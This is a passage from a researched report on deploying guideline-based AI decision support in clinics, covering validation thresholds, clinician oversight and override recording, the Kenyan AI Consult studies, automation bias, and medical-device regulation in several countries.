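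*The silent trial*, published in 2022, reports on an image-reading model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The model had earlier scored 0.90 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, but it scored 0.50 in the silent run. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format all differed from the earlier data. After the developers corrected for these differences, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of patients. A language model could fail similarly if a hospital's notes followed a different template from the test cases.

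No standard method exists for these runs. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by the university found wide variation in how researchers conduct them and what they measure. A hospital therefore has to write its own plan, including how long the run lasts and how many cases it covers. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a British hospital trust used the results to adjust an X-ray system's settings and prepare its formal safety case.

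Reviewing 3,000 patients at five minutes each takes one clinician 250 hours. Reading only the cases where the system and the doctor disagreed would be quicker but would miss the mistakes they both made, so reviewers should also read a random sample of the other cases. Reviewers need to work promptly and have a way to contact the treating doctor, because some disagreements will come from doctors' mistakes that are still affecting patients.

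A silent run can't show how doctors will react to the advice, which requires a trial with working clinicians.

### An example acceptance table

The thresholds below are examples, and a hospital should adjust them to the harm its system could do. A vaccine reminder may need less evidence than a system that recommends chemotherapy. Each person signs for one numbered release, and a release that fails any row cannot enter clinical use.

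| Measure | Threshold | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules tested with a patient who should trigger them and one who narrowly should not | 100% of rules, all correct | Head of the encoding team |
| Cases just below, at and just above each limit | All correct | A clinician who did not write the rules |
| Missing or contradictory facts that could change the advice | The system asks, or shows both entries, every time | Clinical safety officer |
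| Repeat runs | Same recommendation in 30 of 30 runs for each of 50 patients; the wording may vary | Head of testing |
| Recommendations that changed in the latest edition | The system follows the new text every time | Guideline owner's representative |
| Severe errors in blind grading | None in 300 independent cases | Clinical lead for the specialty |
| Moderate errors in blind grading | No more than 6 in the same 300 cases, with omissions listed separately | Clinical lead for the specialty |
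| Each language and high-risk patient group | No severe error in 300 cases, or the system stays off for that group | Clinical lead for that group |
| Silent run | No severe error in 3,000 independent patients | Medical director |

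## Keeping clinicians in control

Once a system is in use, its safety also depends on what clinicians do with its advice. Most suppliers promise that a clinician makes the final decision, but a button marked "accept" is enough to meet that promise formally. Clinicians are in control only if they can tell when the advice is wrong, have time to check it and can reject it without penalty. A hospital can measure this control as the share of wrong advice that clinicians change before it affects a patient.

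The four common arrangements cost different amounts of time and catch different mistakes.

| Arrangement | Clinician's time | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | Only when the clinician asks | Those the clinician already suspects | Those the clinician doesn't suspect |
| Alert when the clinician's plan departs from the guideline | A little at most visits, more when an alert appears | Slips and omissions in the clinician's plan | Those that the clinician and the software both make |
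| AI draft that a clinician approves | Reading and correcting every draft | Visible errors in the draft | Questions nobody asked the patient |
| Action first, then review of a sample | Least | Faults that recur often | Rare faults, and harm done before the review |

### Two versions of one tool in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried both advice on request and automatic alerts. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. Penda began in 2019 with decision trees that gave reminders for a few common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose within 12 months from a national baseline of 40 per cent to over 90 per cent, although Penda was also running other quality programmes.

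The trees covered too few illnesses, so in February 2024 Penda added AI Consult, which sent the clinician's notes to a language model when the clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60 per cent of visits, and often did not act on correct advice.

In January 2025 Penda made the checks automatic. GPT-4o now reviews the notes each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up but can still leave the plan unchanged. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

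Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, though the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579. Outside doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main period, from March, clinicians with the tool made 32 per cent fewer errors in taking the history than those without it, 10 per cent fewer in choosing tests, 16 per cent fewer in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment.

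The published figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57 per cent of visits without the tool and 49 per cent with it. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa 0.22 for treatment). Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt no better eight days later. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

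The alert colours were only a rough guide to whether the treatment was right. Raters found treatment errors in 68 per cent of visits that ended with a red treatment alert, 54 per cent of those that ended with yellow and 34 per cent of those that ended with green. Error rates for the choice of tests were about the same whatever the colour.

Showing clinicians alerts made little difference at first. In the opening weeks, 35 to 40 per cent of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as for clinicians whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote it, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40 per cent among those who did not. The reduction in treatment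 errors grew from 4 per cent, which could have been due to chance, to 13 per cent.

Ranking clinicians this way encourages them to use the tool but weakens their control over it, because they move down the ranking when they ignore a bad alert and up when they give in to it.

### The randomised trial

A formal trial of AI Consult followed almost immediately, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). It randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient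 was in.

Treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. But the 95 per cent confidence interval, from 0.55 to 1.08, includes the possibility of no effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

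The panel did give higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians with the tool, as Korom and colleagues' raters had. Better notes may mean better care, but AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write more, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her find a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Such cases are too rare to show up in a 14-day comparison of this size.

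It is unclear whether the tool lengthens visits. In the earlier study the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, but in the trial both medians were 11 minutes. Nobody in the trial pressed clinicians to act on the alerts, which may explain some of the difference between the studies.

The trial also shows how clinicians handle alerts. The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 91.8 per cent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4 per cent neutral and 4.2 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel considered 71.6 per cent of the clinicians' responses unjustified. In at least 289 of these 716 responses, the clinician must have followed only part of the advice.

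### Drafts that a doctor must approve

Google has tested the third arrangement in a simulation, with actors playing the patients in 60 invented cases. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, g-AMIE, which questions patients by text but is not allowed to give them individual advice. It drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and plan. An experienced family doctor then reads the drafts alongside the conversation, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

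The doctors accepted the message, with or without changes, in 93.3 per cent of cases. They spent about 40 per cent less time than doctors in an earlier study spent on a complete text consultation. But in interviews they described reviewing and editing the notes as hard work, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

Independent doctors judged that the overseeing doctors' edits improved the diagnosis in about 7 per cent of cases and made it worse in 21.7 per cent. They considered the overseeing doctor's final decision appropriate in only half the cases. The overseeing doctors reliably removed details that g-AMIE had invented, which they could check against the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the two groups of doctors may also have disagreed about what the notes were for, since some edits served billing or later care.

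The approving doctor could not ask the patient any questions that g-AMIE had missed without ordering another consultation. Each case came with ten warning symptoms worth asking about, and g-AMIE covered 64 per cent of them, more than the nurses, physician assistants and junior doctors who did the same task.

The time savings may also be smaller in practice. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025) followed 100 hospital doctors who could start each reply to a patient from an AI draft or a blank page. They used the draft for 58 per cent of 919 replies. Replies that kept a substantial part of the draft took 153 seconds on average and those written from scratch took 157, so reading and correcting a draft apparently took about as long as writing a reply.

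### Acting first and reviewing later

AI Consult and g-AMIE both leave the action to a clinician. Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan, comes closer to the fourth arrangement. Vedadi and colleagues report that a doctor has 15 minutes to rate each of its replies, and can correct a reply or take over the conversation. This limits how long a mistake can go uncorrected, but it requires doctors to be on duty whenever patients use the chatbot.

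Reviewing only a sample of actions takes less time than reviewing them all, but it catches far fewer mistakes. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions a week and gets ten wrong, and a doctor reviews 50 at random. The doctor has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the ten mistakes (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40), and any mistakes outside the sample go uncorrected. That may be acceptable for appointment reminders, where mistakes are easy to put right, but not for prescribing.

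The result also depends on who reviews the advice. Penda's quality team audited 100 uses of the first version of AI Consult and rated none of the advice unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) describes a later review of 1,469 records from the same version by an outside panel. The panel found a 7.8 per cent rate of harmful advice, which is the figure given in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*. At that rate, the chance of finding no harmful advice in Penda's sample would have been about one in 3,000. The two teams probably applied different standards, or the advice changed between the audits. Hospitals should therefore have some of the sample reviewed by doctors who have no part in running the system.

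### What clinicians do with wrong advice

The outside panel found harmful advice in 115 records, and in 67 of them it appeared in the clinician's final notes. Clinicians therefore kept out at most 42 per cent of the harmful advice, although some may have planned the same treatment before they saw it. The tool also helped clinicians fully remove a risk from the first version of their notes in 118 records.

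Automation bias is one explanation for the harmful advice that got through, and randomised evidence suggests that it affects even doctors who know about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that gave six invented cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of AI training. All could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, but for half the doctors the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent for diagnosis, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small and used written cases, so it doesn't show how often doctors would follow bad advice about real patients.

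Approving drafts carries the same risk. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which family doctors reviewed AI-written replies that contained errors. More than half the doctors left at least one error uncorrected, and 35 to 45 per cent sent replies containing errors without editing them.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

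Suppose a system advises on 1,000 patients and is wrong about 50 of them, or 5 per cent. If clinicians catch 60 per cent of the wrong advice, they correct 30 cases and miss 20, so the advice remains wrong for 2 per cent of patients. Suppliers often end their calculation with this figure.

The other 950 patients received correct advice. If clinicians wrongly reject a tenth of it, 95 more patients get the wrong care. That brings the total to 115, more than twice the 50 who would have received the wrong care if clinicians had always followed the system.

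With e for the share of advice that is wrong, c for the share of wrong advice that clinicians catch, and r for the share of correct advice that they reject:

wrong in the end = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

Review reduces the total only if r is below ec ÷ (1 − e), which here is 3.2 per cent. Clinicians may well reject more good advice than that. In the Kenyan trial they ignored 232 of the 1,000 red alerts, but the panel had rated only 82 alerts neutral or worse. Clinicians therefore ignored at least 150 alerts that gave good advice, or at least 16 per cent of all the good advice.

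Clinicians still shouldn't follow the system blindly. The calculation counts every rejection of correct advice as harmful, although the doctor's own plan may be just as good. It also counts all mistakes equally, although catching one fatal overdose may be worth many unnecessary rejections. But as the system becomes more accurate, wrongly rejecting its advice causes more harm. A hospital should measure both c and r before launch, using its own clinicians and invented patients.

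### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on a system for years may get worse at noticing its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Agweyu and colleagues cite in their trial report. It followed experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after the centres introduced AI. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could account for part of the fall. The finding also may not apply to choosing a treatment, which is a different skill from spotting a growth on a screen.

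The Kenyan evidence suggests the opposite. When the study began, 45 per cent of visits by clinicians with AI Consult had a red alert on the first check of at least one section. By the end, this had fallen to 35 per cent, while the rate for clinicians who saw no alerts stayed at 45 to 50 per cent. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes. But some may only have learned what to write in a note to avoid an alert, and nobody took the tool away afterwards to see whether the improvement lasted.

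Whether clinicians lose skill may depend on the type of tool. AI Consult comments after clinicians have written their own plan, so they still practise making decisions, whereas a system that writes the plan for them gives them less practice. Hospitals can check for loss of skill by having clinicians work through a few invented cases each year without the tool, which would also prepare them for software outages.

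### What to put on the screen

For serious decisions, the software should record the clinician's provisional plan before it shows any advice. This keeps clinicians practised at making their own decisions and lets the hospital check whether the clinician or the software was right when they disagree. Turlapov's Russian platform shows the doctor the AI's decision first, so a hospital using it cannot make that comparison. However, doctors who have committed to a plan may defend it and so reject more correct recommendations. A hospital could test this by asking for a provisional plan at a random half of visits and comparing the results. It should not ask for one before routine reminders, where the extra work would outweigh any benefit.

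The system should show the source passage and the patient facts that triggered the advice next to the advice itself. Several Penda clinicians asked for closer alignment with Kenyan guidelines, and one complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. If the alert had listed the facts it was based on, the clinician could have seen at once that vomiting was missing. A rule executor can supply this list from its log.

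The system should express uncertainty in a way the doctor can act on. "Kidney function unknown: result needed before choosing a dose" is more useful than "82 per cent confident", especially if nobody has checked how often advice with that label is right. The screen should also show whether the guideline's recommendation is strong or conditional. Adding the words "no problem found" to the green tick would make it safer, since a third of the treatments that ended with a green tick contained an error.

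### Recording overrides

Hospitals can't rely on clinicians to report bad advice voluntarily. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at Cliniques Universitaires Saint-Luc, a teaching hospital in Brussels. The assistant runs Qwen3-235B on the hospital's own machines and uses retrieval to answer from patient records, local documents and medical literature. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with it, and 64 per cent of the physicians used it daily. After the hospital opened it to everyone, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months.

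Voluntary feedback fell once use became routine, and Griot and colleagues conclude that hospitals also need automatic monitoring. Users averaged about three conversations a month, compared with 17 in the pilot, so a pilot with keen volunteers is a poor guide to the feedback a hospital will get later. Most people used the assistant to summarise records, find information and draft notes, so the study provides little evidence about how doctors respond to treatment advice.

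The feedback clinicians do give may also be too favourable. Penda's clinicians rated 12.5 per cent of AI Consult's responses, and 94.5 per cent of those ratings were a thumbs up. An override record is more informative because the software creates it whenever a clinician departs from the advice. It should include the release number, the rule, the patient facts, the clinician's reason and whether the advice appeared on screen. During the first month of Penda's rollout, a baby with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the software generated several red alerts. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them, because the software did not yet record acknowledgements.

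A short list of reasons lets the hospital send each override to someone who can act on it.

| Clinician's reason | Example | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| A patient fact is wrong or missing | The software missed a note about vomiting | The team responsible for extracting facts |
| The rule doesn't match the guideline | The rule omits an exception in the published text | The encoding team |
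| The hospital can't provide the care | The pharmacy has run out of the drug | The hospital's managers |
| The advice doesn't suit this patient, or the patient declined | A frail patient prefers fewer drugs | The clinical lead, as totals and a sample |
| The guideline itself seems wrong or out of date | A new trial contradicts the recommendation | The guideline owner |

The hospital should remove names and group similar overrides before sending them to the guideline owner. One doctor's disagreement is weak evidence of a fault in a recommendation, but 40 doctors rejecting it for the same reason may have found one. Managers shouldn't rank doctors by how often they override, because doctors who fear a bad ranking will accept advice they doubt. The record of each override should be factual, partly because it may later matter for the clinician's legal liability.

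Asking doctors for a reason only when they reject advice makes acceptance the quicker choice and so encourages automation bias. For high-risk treatments, the software can offset this by asking doctors who accept the advice to confirm the fact it depends on, such as today's potassium result.

### When friction makes doctors ignore the tool

Every extra step gives busy doctors a reason to stop reading. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of older prescribing software and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of safety alerts. Some overrides were sensible, since many alerts were irrelevant. But a doctor who dismisses irrelevant warnings all day will eventually dismiss one that matters, which clinicians call alert fatigue.

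Penda had the same problem. In early tests, AI Consult raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians in a busy clinic could not reasonably fill, so Penda relaxed the threshold. A software fault also meant that acknowledging one alert could set off another. After these fixes, clinicians who answered a survey still complained of alert fatigue and of advice that kept changing during the visit. These accounts come from staff and from the organisation that built the tool, and they do not measure how fatigue affected patients. Red alerts appeared on the first check in 35 per cent of visits, so a clinician who saw 30 patients a day would still get pop-ups for about ten of them.

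The objection rules out using every safeguard for every piece of advice, but it doesn't justify removing them all, because advice on request causes little friction and Penda's clinicians didn't ask for it in about 40 per cent of visits. Pop-ups and compulsory reasons should be reserved for advice where a mistake could cause serious harm. A line of text that the doctor may ignore is enough for the rest.

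The hospital can use the override records to keep the number of alerts down. If doctors reject a particular alert nine times out of ten and reviewers agree with them, the hospital should correct the rule or switch the alert off. If reviewers judge the alert correct, the hospital should first check whether it appears too late or is hard to understand, then talk to the doctors who reject it.

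## Getting permission from regulators and ministries

Before clinicians use a guideline system on patients, its supplier has to find out whether the law treats it as a medical device. Broadly, a medical device is a product that its maker intends for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease, and software can qualify on its own. The maker's instructions and advertising largely determine the intended purpose, so labelling a system "for information only" does little to exempt it if the supplier advertises that it improves prescribing.

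Software that only displays guidelines is rarely a medical device, because every doctor who looks up a topic gets the same text. It usually becomes one when it combines the text with a patient's data to recommend a treatment. A ministry's approval of the guideline doesn't change this, because the approval covers only the text.

Companies that sell general-purpose chatbots usually avoid medical device rules by saying their products have no medical purpose. If a hospital adds its guidelines to such a model and has it advise on patients, the hospital has given it a medical purpose and may unintentionally take on a manufacturer's legal duties.

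### One product under four sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a tool for type 2 diabetes. A language model reads the patient's record and lists the facts, a rule executor applies the national guideline to them, and the screen shows the doctor a recommended drug, the source passage and the facts behind the recommendation.

| Where | Is the tool a medical device? | Likely route | What could change the answer |
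|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Possibly not | No official review if it meets four conditions | Reading ECGs or images, urgent decisions, advice given directly to patients |
| European Union | Yes | Class IIa or higher, with an outside assessment | The harm that wrong advice could do |
| Great Britain | Probably | Often Class I, where the company declares its own compliance | New classification rules, now in preparation |
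| Russia | Yes | State registration, in the highest risk class | Whether the tool uses AI |

In the United States, Congress excluded some decision support from the definition of a device in 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains the exclusion in guidance that it revised in January 2026. Software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG.
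- It displays or analyses medical information, which can include clinical guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The revision helps guideline software because guidelines often lead to a single answer. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA now does not plan to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is only an enforcement policy, which the agency can reverse more easily than Congress can change the law.

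The diabetes tool has a good chance of qualifying, because the doctor can see the rule, the passage and the patient facts. If the language model chose the drug itself, the company would find it harder to show the doctor the real basis, since a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Turlapov's heart attack tree would not qualify, because its AI reads an ECG and because the FDA considers that a doctor making an urgent decision has too little time to review the basis for the advice.

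American clinics can use a tool that meets all four conditions even if no regulator has examined it, so the hospital's own tests become the main safeguard.

The EU would treat the same tool as a device. In December 2017 its Court of Justice ruled that similar French software, which compared a patient's data with the drugs a doctor was considering and warned of interactions and excessive doses, was a device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is in Class IIa by default, in IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage the patient's health or lead to surgery, and in III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must approve products in all three classes before sale. A tool that recommends chemotherapy would probably be in a higher class than one that suggests a routine change of diabetes drug.

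A device that contains AI and needs a notified body is also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay does not affect the device rules, so the diabetes tool still needs a notified body now. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for medical software, and a supplier should check the status of that proposal before choosing a device class.

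Combining rules with a language model also makes it harder to tell how the AI Act applies. The act's introductory text excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined, so the act does not cover a program that executes hand-written rules, but it does cover the language model that supplies the program with patient facts. The trade association MedTech Europe has told the Commission that devices combining the two face legal uncertainty, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). Rules that a language model drafted and clinicians corrected, as in the Imperial College project, are even harder to classify, because people did not define them alone. Suppliers should plan for the act to cover the whole product.

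Great Britain still relies on its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU device rules. In its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explains that it regulates AI devices under the 2002 regulations as a type of software, with intended purpose as a core principle. The agency generally treats decision support as a device when the software reasons about a patient's data, but not when it only supplies reference information. Many such tools are in Class I, so the diabetes company could declare its own compliance and register the product without an outside assessment. NHS safety standards separately require both the supplier and the hospital to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that they have identified the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level.

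Roszdravnadzor, Russia's federal health inspectorate, registers medical devices. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for medical use and it interprets patient data in a way that affects clinical decisions. Both the diabetes tool and Turlapov's platform meet this definition. Since 2020 the Ministry of Health has put software that uses AI in class 3, the highest risk class. The supplier needs technical tests, clinical trials and an expert review before registration. Fedorov and colleagues found that just over half of the registered AI devices they counted analyse images, so reviewers have less experience with software that recommends treatment.

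The diabetes tool carries the same risk in all four places, so a hospital shouldn't take "not a medical device" to mean "low risk". To approve a tool, a notified body examines the supplier's evidence and working methods, but it does not normally compare every encoded rule with the ministry's text, so somebody else has to do that.

### The UK commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise the government on future rules. Its remit covered accountability, clinical practice and how hospitals manage AI, as well as devices (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). The commission heard from more than 12,000 patients, clinicians, developers and others, and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026.

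The National Commission's main conclusion was that regulators rely too heavily on a single assessment before release. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that this approach suits products that stay much the same, whereas AI products may change quickly and perform differently from one hospital to another. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* gives the numbers of several recommendations that would affect guideline software. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) identifies the recommendation on classification as the first.

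| Number | What the commission recommends | What it could mean for the diabetes tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clearer rules on which AI products are devices and in which class | The tool might need an outside assessment |
| 6 | Agreeing planned changes with the regulator in advance | The company could make some updates within set limits |
| 18 | Clear and, where appropriate, standard ways to report problems and share information | A fault in one hospital reaches the others sooner |
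| 28 | Contracts that allocate duties between manufacturer and healthcare provider | The hospital knows who checks the extracted patient facts |
| 33 | Staff training by healthcare providers | Clinicians can practise spotting wrong advice |
| 37 | Clear public information on safety concerns | Patients can learn why the tool was switched off |
| 42 | Early written advice on classification and the route to market | The company learns its likely class before it finishes building |

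The most relevant proposal for language models may be to regulate each function of a product according to what it does. The industry association techUK, in *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, gives the example of "ambient voice" software, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. If such a product also recommended drugs, regulators would concentrate on the recommendations. This avoids regulating note-taking as strictly as prescribing advice, but the two functions may not be separable. If the notes omit a patient's kidney disease and the recommendation relies on those notes, an error in the lightly regulated function can make the recommendation dangerous.

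The commission also wants it to be clearer when low-risk decision support is not a device. techUK welcomes this, and reports that two-thirds of industry respondents to the commission's call for evidence thought the current framework restricted innovation. Companies have an interest in lighter rules, but unclear rules can also delay useful products. For guideline software, the boundary should depend on what happens if the advice is wrong. The doctor still has to apply the guideline if a tool only prints its text, but not if the tool names a drug for a particular patient.

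The commission recommends monitoring AI devices for as long as they are in use, and taking further action if their performance gets worse. *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026) reports that Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, described the new systems to Reuters as "non-predictable" algorithms, and interprets this to mean systems that adapt while doctors use them. A language model in a fixed release doesn't learn from its users, but its advice can still get worse when a hospital changes its note templates or starts treating different patients, so the argument for monitoring still applies.

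Mondaq expects the change to create more work for suppliers and hospitals, which would have to collect performance data and act on it. The data will be of little use unless somebody judges whether the advice was right. Counting how often doctors accepted the advice would not show this, given how much harmful advice stayed in the final notes in Kenya.

### What the government has committed to

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in a response published as the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its main dated commitments are:

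- From October 2026, the MHRA takes applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers and health services to test regulatory methods. This phase concentrates on monitoring devices after release.
- By December 2026, the MHRA publishes draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices.
- By the end of 2026, the government publishes a draft implementation plan, and by spring 2027 a full one with deadlines for the whole NHS.
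- In 2027, the MHRA starts consulting on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them.

The acceptance did not immediately change the law, as Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) points out. A company preparing the diabetes tool in late 2026 still has to follow the 2002 regulations, but the tool may move to a higher class before the company has recovered its costs. The safest course is to collect the evidence a higher class would require, since a hospital would want most of it anyway.

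The government has also promised to change the law, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). A health bill would let ministers create a system in which the MHRA assesses and licenses devices itself. At present, private approved bodies assess devices above Class I. Arnold & Porter note that the bill leaves the details to later regulations.

### Six powers a ministry can use

People who call for "ministerial control" of medical AI may mean any of six powers. A ministry can hold some of these without the others, and no single power lets it check everything.

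| Power | What the ministry decides | What this leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the text | Which recommendations are official | How software interprets them |
| Signing the encoded version | Whether the rules match the text | Whether the software gets the patient facts right |
| Licensing the software | Whether suppliers may sell it | Whether each hospital uses it safely |
| Running it | Which release is live, and where the data go | The ministry's own mistakes |
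| Paying for it | Which products hospitals can afford | Products that hospitals buy with other money |
| Suspending it | When the advice must stop | What doctors use in its place |

The question of who can approve the encoded version of a guideline gets too little attention. When clinicians checked the Imperial College rules for lung cancer, they found something wrong or missing in nearly half the translations. A ministry that approved only the published text would have missed those faults. People who know the guideline should sign one numbered set of rules, with the reviewers' objections attached. This is manageable, since the project's two cancer guidelines produced 96 rules in total.

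A ministry that signs the rules can publish them for every supplier to use. It then needs far less control over the rest of the product, and companies can compete on how well their products read records and present advice. If the ministry signs nothing, it has to judge each company's interpretation of the guidelines separately or trust all of them.

EU ministries have less freedom over licensing. In the 2017 case, France required national certification for prescribing software. The Court of Justice held that once a device function carries the CE mark, which shows that it meets EU requirements, the product can be sold across the EU without further certification of that function. A French or German ministry therefore cannot simply add its own licence. It can still decide what to buy or reimburse, so it could refuse to pay for a tool that does not use the signed rules.

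Payment decisions also need evidence that device approval may not provide. Fedorov and colleagues argue that AI should undergo health technology assessment, which compares a product's benefits with its costs. A diabetes tool could be safe and accurate but change so few prescriptions that the money would be better spent on nurses' salaries.

### Singapore's SIMFONI

Singapore offers an example of many of these powers combined in one project. On 9 June 2026 its health minister, Ong Ye Kung, announced the Singapore Medical Foundation AI Model, or SIMFONI, a set of models adapted to local patients and medical practice. The Straits Times' *AI models tuned to S'pore patients' clinical data being built* (2026) reports that one model will help doctors manage diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol. It is meant to identify patients who may need early treatment, check the national clinical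 guidelines, and use the patient's history to suggest treatments or complications to consider. Another project will turn conversations, eye images and records into clinical notes on eye disease. Doctors will make the final decision.

Ong argues for local models because most medical AI learns from Western patients. Asian patients, for example, tend to develop diabetes at a lower body mass index. He compared SIMFONI to a doctor who had attended the local medical school. But a model trained on local doctors' records also learns from the times they departed from the guidelines for no good reason. The guideline check is supposed to catch these departures. It will work best if a rule executor performs it with signed rules, because a model that has learned a local habit may also miss it when checking its own advice.

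A national body could also achieve much of what Ong wants without training a model. If the guideline sets a lower body mass index threshold for screening Asian patients, an encoded rule can apply it exactly. Local training is more useful for reading Singaporean doctors' abbreviations and recognising patterns that no guideline describes.

The Consortium for Clinical Research and Innovation Singapore runs SIMFONI, with support from the health ministry's research council office and funding through MOH Holdings, the holding company for Singapore's public hospitals. The plan is to use the models throughout public healthcare when they are ready, although Ong gave no date. Singapore's device regulator, the Health Sciences Authority, is also a statutory board under the health ministry. This concentration under one ministry could help a correction reach all three public hospital groups together, since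 they are due to share one electronic record system by 2028. It also means that the organisations that pay for the models, use them and regulate them all answer to the same minister.

### Utah's permission in stages

Regulators don't have to choose between full permission and none. Utah has used a staged approach for software that renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. On 6 January 2026 the state's Department of Commerce gave the company Doctronic an exemption from state rules under Utah's AI Policy Act. Empirical Health's *The government wants AI doctors* sets out the terms:

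- The AI may renew about 190 common drugs, including statins, contraceptives, antidepressants and drugs for high blood pressure.
- It may not diagnose a new condition or start a new prescription.
- The exemption excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need laboratory monitoring.
- A physician reviews the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug.
- The pilot lasts 12 months.

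Prescription renewal is a sensible place to start because a clinician has already chosen the drug. The software still has to detect changes in the patient's condition, such as a pregnancy or a new kidney problem. The laboratory exclusion needs a drug-by-drug list, since guidelines recommend periodic kidney tests for several common blood pressure drugs.

Having physicians review 250 early cases is a useful safeguard, but the sample is small. If they found no severe errors in 250 independent renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent. If a class contains five drugs and most of the early patients take one of them, the other four could pass with hardly any review. A better design would set a minimum number of reviewed cases for each drug, resume physician review after each new release, and keep checking a random sample indefinitely.

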